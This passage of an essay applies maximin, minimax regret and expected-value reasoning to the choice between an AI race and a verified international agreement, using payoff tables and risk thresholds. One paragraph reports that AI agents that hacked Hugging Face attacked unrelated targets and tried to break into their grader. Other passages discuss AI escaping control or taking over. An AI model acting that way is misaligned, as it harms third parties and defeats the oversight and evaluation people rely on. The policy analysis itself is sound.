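Harsanyi and Rawls also disagreed about whose worst outcome matters. Harsanyi described a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and one dying of cancer. Giving priority to the worst-off would mean treating the cancer patient, whom the drug could help for only a few months. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) separates two ideas that this example might confuse: judging a society by how its worst-off members live, which is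 a view about fairness, and using maximin as a rule for uncertain choices. He defended the first without relying on the second. Rawls also replied that his principle was for the basic structure of society, not for small decisions such as a doctor's. Harsanyi thought this reply failed, since a national health service makes the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients.

Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi started from different moral ideals, and that people mistake their dispute for a technical one about decision theory. Harsanyi's imagined chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, and so adds up everyone's interests impersonally. Rawls wanted terms that each separate person could accept. A government can therefore agree with Harsanyi about the flight to Chicago and still refuse to let a few citizens bear a terrible loss for a higher average.

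### Can an unused option change the answer?

The best-known objection to minimax regret, from the statistician Herman Chernoff, is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Savage devotes several pages to this objection.

Suppose the government learns of a fourth crop, Reckless, which would give 150 in good conditions and −200 in bad ones. The best result in good conditions is now 150, so the regrets there rise to 50 for Bold, 90 for Middle and 140 for Safe. The three crops' regrets in bad conditions stay the same. The largest regrets become 80 for Bold, 90 for Middle, 140 for Safe and 200 for Reckless. The government therefore switches from Middle to Bold because of a crop that it rejects. Savage compares this to a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken after hearing that the butcher has geese.

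He replied that the rule is only a rough guide for cases where nobody can say which option is best. The switch can even make sense for a committee, since duck may be a reasonable compromise if some members want chicken and others learn that they could have had goose. This reasoning works less well for a single decision-maker, who should not need to know about Reckless to compare Bold with Middle. In politics, the rule also gives power to whoever draws up the list of options, since an official who favoured Bold could get it by adding Reckless. Agreeing on the list first would help, as would excluding options that nobody seriously proposes.

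Maximin and expected value both avoid this problem, because an option's worst result and its expected value stay the same whatever else is on the list. But expected value requires probabilities, so a government that wants to avoid both probabilities and Chernoff's objection has reason to return to maximin, even though maximin tends to ignore evidence.

### Does expected value already give enough caution?

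Harsanyi believed that maximin gives reasonable answers only where expected value would give the same answer or nearly the same one. The values used to calculate expected value have to reflect how much each result matters. He noted that someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 may attach very high importance to a large sum and little to a small one. Likewise, a person who dreads disaster can give it a very low value, and choosing by expected value then leads to caution.

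Under Rawls's condition about gains, for example, people care little about anything above a guaranteed minimum, so the values for good conditions should be close together, say 12 for Bold, 11 for Middle and 10 for Safe. If the results for bad conditions stay the same, a government that maximizes expected value will choose Safe unless bad conditions have a probability below 1 in 21. It needs no special rule to do this, and it can still take a risk that is tiny.

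This is the most persuasive case for expected value, but the policy it favours still depends on a probability. If experts can say only that the chance of bad conditions is between 1% and 20%, expected value favours Bold at 1% and Safe at 20%. An official must then pick a number in that range, and that choice determines the policy.

Very large losses cause a further difficulty. If the original value of Bold in bad conditions were −1,000,000 instead of −80, someone using expected value would reject Bold whenever the chance of bad conditions was above about 1 in 25,000. If the loss were a hundred times larger, a chance of 1 in 2.5 million would be enough. Someone using expected value can thus give a tiny risk almost as much influence as someone using maximin does, and the result depends on an estimate that nobody can test.

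Some rules lie between expected value and maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) considers versions of worst-case reasoning that give bad results more weight without ignoring everything else. These can be based on a dislike of unknown probabilities or of risk itself, and Buchak thinks the dislike of risk is the better foundation. In a simple version, an option's value is its worst result plus the possible improvement multiplied by *p*² instead of *p*, where *p* is the probability of the improvement. With a 70% chance of good conditions, Bold is worth −80 + 0.49 × 180, or 8.2. Middle is worth 19.2 and Safe 4.9, so this rule selects Middle, while expected value would select Bold. Maximin is the extreme case in which an uncertain improvement counts for nothing. The intermediate rules still need probabilities, and people would have to agree on how much extra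 weight to give bad results.

### Three kinds of worst-case disadvantage

Saying that a policy has the smallest "worst-case disadvantage" may mean that its worst result is less bad in absolute terms than any other policy's. It may also mean that the most it could fall short of the best available choice is smaller than for any other policy. Or it may mean that, at worst, it leaves a state less far behind its rivals than any other policy would, however well or badly off the state is.

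Suppose a neighbouring country has the same climate, the same crops and the same values for each result, and has already chosen Bold. The table shows how each option would do.

| Option | Worst absolute result | Largest regret | Furthest behind the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | −80 | 80 | 0 |
| Middle | −20 | 40 | 40 |
| Safe | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Safe has the best worst-case result, Middle has the smallest maximum regret, and Bold has the smallest maximum relative disadvantage. A government that copies its neighbour can never fall behind it, even if bad conditions leave both countries at −80. A government that chooses Safe avoids any loss in bad conditions, but its neighbour ends up 90 units ahead in good conditions.

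The relative ranking depends on what the neighbour does. If the neighbour had chosen Safe, the largest gaps would be 80 for Bold, 20 for Middle and 0 for Safe, so Safe would be best. If the neighbour might choose any of the three crops, the largest possible gaps are 80, 40 and 90, the same as the largest regrets. They match because the furthest a country can fall behind a neighbour with the same options is the gap between its own result and the best result available in those conditions, which is the definition of regret. The two measures can differ when the neighbour's choice is known, when the countries have different options, or when one country's choice affects the other's result.

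Whether relative disadvantage should count depends on what is at stake. Food feeds people equally well however much their neighbors have, but military strength and social status matter largely by comparison. Harsanyi described a version of this for income, in which a person whose pay rises while everyone else's stays the same gains status as well as money, but gains no status if all incomes rise together.

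A government can include this concern in the values by subtracting a penalty for each unit by which it trails its neighbour. Suppose the neighbour has chosen Bold and the government uses maximin. If the penalty is less than a third of a unit, the government still chooses Safe. Above a third, it chooses Middle, because trailing by 90 in good conditions under Safe is now worse than losing 20 in bad conditions under Middle. Above 3.5, it chooses Bold and accepts a possible result of −80 to be sure of keeping level.

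## Does worst-case reasoning favour an AI agreement?

People use worst-case reasoning to argue both for an AI agreement and for racing. Advocates of an agreement fear that developers will lose control of an AI system, while advocates of racing fear that a rival state will use AI to dominate theirs. Worst-case reasoning therefore favours neither policy until someone has ranked these disasters and worked out which policies would prevent them.

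### What each side fears

Arthur Compton, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb, set a limit on acceptable risk rather than following maximin. Asked about the possibility that the first test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take a chance on ending humanity. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this as an extreme position, and on its own it does sound like maximin. But in the same interview, with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton said he would have gone ahead if the chance was below about three in a million.

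In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues also argue from a limit on acceptable risk. They report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and call this unacceptable because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Such a limit would permit a small enough chance of extinction, which maximin would not, and applying it doesn't require estimating the value of AI's benefits, as an expected value calculation would.

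Other advocates appeal to precaution without specifying a limit on training. The Club of Rome, an international network of scholars and public figures, has asked the UN General Assembly for a special session on artificial general intelligence. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) defends the request, arguing that governments should prepare before their choices become hard to reverse. A special session has very small downsides, so almost any decision rule would favour holding one, but a limit on training has far larger downsides and needs a better argument.

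American officials who oppose a slowdown mostly talk about the relative disadvantage of falling behind. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that there could be no moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). In June, two members of Congress, Brian Mast and Jim Banks, expressed concern that China was eroding the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*).

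Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes more fully what might follow if China led. Authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because a close race would push companies to skip safety measures. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that its proposals would hold back. Its argument compares a future in which democracies lead with one in which China is level or ahead, which cannot show whether either leader would keep control of its AI.

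Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds both fears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and the benefits are too large to give up. He also argues that careful developers can lower the chance of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. His reasoning is closest to an expected-value calculation in which the probabilities depend on the policy chosen.

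### Racing, restraint and inspections

Suppose a state can race, hold back with no way of checking on its rival, or join an agreement with inspections. It does not know whether the AI that the race produces will be controllable. The numbers below are invented, but their ranking reflects what both sides fear.

| Option | Controllable AI, rival holds back | Controllable AI, rival races | Uncontrollable AI, rival holds back | Uncontrollable AI, rival races |
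|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50 | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Unchecked restraint | 30 | −100 | 30 | −1,000 |
| Verified agreement | 25 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The −100 represents domination by a rival, and the −1,000 represents a loss of control that harms everyone, whoever caused it. The agreement scores slightly lower than mutual restraint because inspections cost money and expose secrets. In the agreement's row, "rival races" means that the rival cheats and the other members stop it in time.

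Unchecked restraint has the same worst result as racing, −1,000, because a state that holds back does nothing to prevent its rival from losing control. The agreement's worst result is 5, so maximin favours it. All of that advantage comes from verification, because a treaty without inspections would have the same payoffs as unchecked restraint, however sincere its members were when they signed.

Minimax regret also favours an agreement. If AI is uncontrollable and the rival holds back, a state that races gets −1,000 when it could have had 30, a regret of 1,030. Under the agreement, the state's largest regret is 25, which is what it gives up if AI is controllable and it could have raced alone. Fist and Khan call their proposals "low-regret" in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, but few people in this debate calculate regret.

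If states maximise expected value, the answer depends on *q*, the probability that AI is uncontrollable. A state that is certain its rival will hold back can expect 50(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q* from racing and 25 from the agreement. It should race only if *q* is below 25/1,050, or about 2.4%. If the rival is certain to race or cheat, the threshold falls to about 0.5%, because winning a contested race is worth less.

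The 10% that Scher and colleagues cite is well above both thresholds, but the thresholds depend on the payoffs. If an uncontested win were worth 500 instead of 50, the state should race at any risk up to about 32%. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, it should not race at any risk above 0.25%. People who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about racing if they value victory differently.

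When the only alternative to racing is restraint without verification, expected value can favour racing. Against a rival that is certain to race, racing yields 10 instead of −100 if AI is controllable, and both choices yield −1,000 if it is not. Racing is then at least as good as restraint, however dangerous AI is. Officials who expect China to race regardless therefore have a sound argument against stopping alone, but not against an agreement that would stop China too.

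*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result with a more general expected-value model. The first country to finish gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and each loses *c* if either speeds up. Two countries moving at the same speed have an even chance of finishing first, but a cautious country facing a fast one finishes first with probability *x*. A country that speeds up alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*. If *A* is 60, *B* is 10 and *x* is 0.3, this gain is 10. When *c* is below 10, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. When *c* is above 10, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual racing is stable too, because a country that expects its rival to speed up will lose *c* anyway.

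Some governments might consider domination by a rival as bad as extinction. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. Both options have the same worst case, so maximin, which compares only worst cases, favours neither. A state that wants the smaller chance of disaster will race. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would lead such a state to hold back instead.

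A state that wants only to avoid falling behind would count a shared catastrophe as a disadvantage of zero, because if both states lose everything, neither is behind the other. Changing the catastrophe's payoff from −1,000 to −1,000,000 would make no difference. "We must stay ahead" is therefore an incomplete reason to race, because it leaves out the main danger of racing.

### If inspectors can miss a cheat

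The agreement looks best in the table partly because the table assumes that inspectors never fail. If a rival cheats and nobody stops it, a member of the agreement gets −100 if the rival's AI is controllable and −1,000 if it is not. The next table includes this possibility. It also assumes that two racing states are evenly matched and that a cheating state gains no lead if it is stopped in time.

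| Option | Worst result | Largest regret | Furthest behind the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −1,000 | 1,030 | 0 |
| Unchecked restraint | −1,000 | 1,005 | 150 |
| Agreement with fallible inspections | −1,000 | 110 | 150 |

All three options now have the same worst result, so maximin cannot rank them. Minimax regret still favours the agreement by a wide margin. If an undetected cheat builds an AI that nobody can control, the state would have suffered the same catastrophe whatever it had chosen, so its regret is zero. The rule that minimises relative disadvantage now favours racing, whereas with perfect inspections it ranked racing and the agreement equally.

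A government using maximin could break the tie by also asking which option leads to the worst result in fewer circumstances. It would then choose the agreement, which ends in catastrophe only if AI is uncontrollable, the rival cheats and inspectors miss it. Racing would end in catastrophe under those conditions and many others.

Expected value can show how good the inspectors need to be. If a rival is certain to cheat and there is a 10% chance that AI is uncontrollable, racing is worth −91 on average. The agreement is worth 5 if the members stop the cheating and −190 if they don't, so it beats racing if they succeed more than about 51% of the time. They would need to succeed 96% of the time if the chance of uncontrollable AI were 1%, but only 10% of the time if it were 50%. Weak verification is therefore easier to justify when AI is more dangerous, because racing is then a worse alternative.

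Detecting a violation does not stop it. If the only response is to resume racing, the members get 10 or −1,000, and the agreement no longer removes the worst case. Detection could still make the worst case less likely by deterring a rival from cheating. But if a member cheated anyway, only force, sabotage or a change of mind by its own government could slow it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that force is available, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify a war.

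### Which catastrophes are realistic?

Maximin needs a limit on which outcomes count, and here its recommendation depends on that limit. Gardiner's version of the rule considers only realistic threats. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that President Trump said in September 2026 that critics of AI were raising scenarios that would not happen. He was applying a filter of this kind. If loss of control is unrealistic, only the columns for controllable AI remain. The worst result is then 10 for racing and 5 for the agreement, so maximin favours racing.

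If loss of control is realistic and undetected cheating is not, maximin favours the agreement. If both are realistic, it gives a tie. If a government thinks it unrealistic that the rival would race at all, maximin favours unchecked restraint, which would then have a payoff of at least 30. A government could reach any of these conclusions while claiming to prepare for the worst.

The evidence that people could lose control of AI comes from small failures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Governments have handled disasters on that scale before. Predicting extinction requires further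 assumptions, mainly that AI becomes much more capable before anyone learns to control it.

The fear of Chinese dominance rests on a similar mix of evidence and extrapolation. Anthropic points out that China's government already uses AI for surveillance in Xinjiang, which shows how it might use a stronger system at home but not that a lead in AI would let it dominate other countries. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest, and notes that Amodei made a version of the argument in January 2025.

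Bauschard also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all those other strengths irrelevant. Katzke and Futerman develop this point. An AI that could overwhelm every army, including nuclear-armed ones, would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. It would probably also have improved very quickly, leaving little time to make it safe. So anyone who treats total dominance by a rival as realistic has good reason to treat loss of control as realistic too. Someone who expects AI to bring only moderate advantages can consistently dismiss both.

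The plausibility of undetected cheating will change over time. In the earlier example of a secret training run, a cheater needed 10,000 chips at the start and only 46 three years later. A government could therefore reasonably dismiss the danger of a hidden project when an agreement began but have to take it seriously within five years.

A limit on risk handles this better than a line between realistic and unrealistic. Suppose governments will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe. Racing with a 10% chance of uncontrollable AI exceeds that limit, but an agreement might not. If the rival has a 30% chance of cheating and inspectors have a 20% chance of missing it, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%. Better inspections lower the figure further, whereas under maximin they make no difference until they are perfect. The drawback is that someone has to estimate all three probabilities,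 which maximin was supposed to avoid. Neither racing nor the agreement would meet Compton's limit of three in a million.

### Whose worst case counts?

The 2.4% threshold applies to a leader with no serious competitor. The United States is months ahead, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that it could safely extend its lead much further. If China saw that it was about to lose permanently, it might attack American data centres or chip factories. If it thought it could still win, the race would be too close for the leader to slow down for safety. This weakens Anthropic's hope that a longer lead would leave more room for caution. The danger of an attack, however, depends on China believing that second place would be intolerable.

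A follower should favour the agreement more than a leader does. Suppose AI is certainly controllable, the leader is racing, and the follower has a 20% chance of overtaking it. If winning is worth 50 and losing −100, racing has an expected value of −70 for the follower, compared with 25 for an agreement. The follower therefore prefers the agreement even without any fear of losing control of AI. It may still refuse if the terms freeze its present position or if inspections would expose its armed forces.

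The leading countries might also be unsure which of them would win. In the example, a state with an even chance of winning or losing expects −25, so it would be better off with any settlement worth more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to share some of the resources that AI brings while neither knows who would otherwise dominate. This kind of deal becomes harder to reach as the likely winner becomes clear, because that country then has less reason to insure itself against losing.

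A small state with no AI industry cannot race, but it would share fully in any catastrophe. Suppose it would gain 15 from cheaper medicines and services if others raced successfully, and 10 under an agreement that slowed them down. By expected value, it should prefer the race only if the chance of losing control is below about 0.5%, roughly a fifth of the level that an uncontested leader would accept. A leader that counts only its own losses will therefore take risks that most of the people exposed to them would refuse.

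Still, not every small state should want a strict agreement. If the race would bring a poor country 50 in better health and higher incomes, and the agreement only 10, its threshold rises to 3.8%, above the leader's. The gap between these benefits depends largely on whether the agreement includes access to AI. For such a country, the chips and finished models on offer matter as much to the decision as the limits on training.

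Under plain maximin, a small state has no reason to sign anything, because its own signature doesn't change the worst case. Under the other rules it has better reasons, since signing is a small burden and many signatures together can close off places to hide chips. Fairness is another reason to take part. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* concludes from fairness that a body with wider legitimacy than a single coalition should have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

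A global rule of minimising relative disadvantage would serve small states badly. Under that rule, each leading state should match the other and give no weight to harm to everyone else. Small states are already far behind in AI and will remain so whoever wins. Many of them may see little difference between domination by a rival of the United States and dependence on the United States.

### Could a world body be the worst case?

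A body able to stop AI development in the United States and China would have more power over them than any international organisation has today. Its officials, or the states that controlled them, might use that power to protect their own companies, steal secrets or hold back a political opponent. At worst, they could keep the strongest AI for themselves and make their position permanent. If that outcome also scores −1,000, the agreement loses its advantage under maximin even with perfect inspections.

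The objection is fair, but it applies to racing as well. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over their own country, making a coup much easier. A race would leave little time to build safeguards against this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei has named AI companies as a source of danger, since they control the data centres and can influence millions of users. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but think the present course has more.

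What the world body owns mainly determines how bad its worst case is. An inspectorate that counts chips and checks records can leak secrets or make false accusations, but it has no advanced AI to use to dominate anyone. An international laboratory that held the only legal frontier model would be far more dangerous in the wrong hands. MIRI's draft falls between these. Its executive council, which would begin with only the United States and China, would build no AI of its own but would decide which training runs could go ahead. Other countries could reasonably fear that these two would relax the limits for themselves.

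The harm from delay is less dramatic than extinction but more certain. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose each year of delay leads to 5 million deaths that faster progress would have prevented. That is about one in 1,600 of the world's 8 billion people, so counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. A twenty-year delay would lead to 100 million deaths and would have to cut the chance by 1.25 points.

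Those thresholds are easy to meet if the risk is 10% and the delay removes a good part of it. But the extra time has to be useful, and Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He expects that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. The halt MIRI proposes could last for decades. After the first few years, researchers might have learned most of what they could from existing models, while the deaths from delay continued.

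Under maximin, delay matters only if it could lead to an outcome as bad as the other disasters. That might happen if a halt became permanent, or if people went without an AI that could have stopped a pandemic. A fixed term with a vote on renewal would limit both the lost benefits and the time in which anyone could abuse the body's power. But every member would also know when the race might start again, and would have a reason to spend the last year of the term preparing for it.
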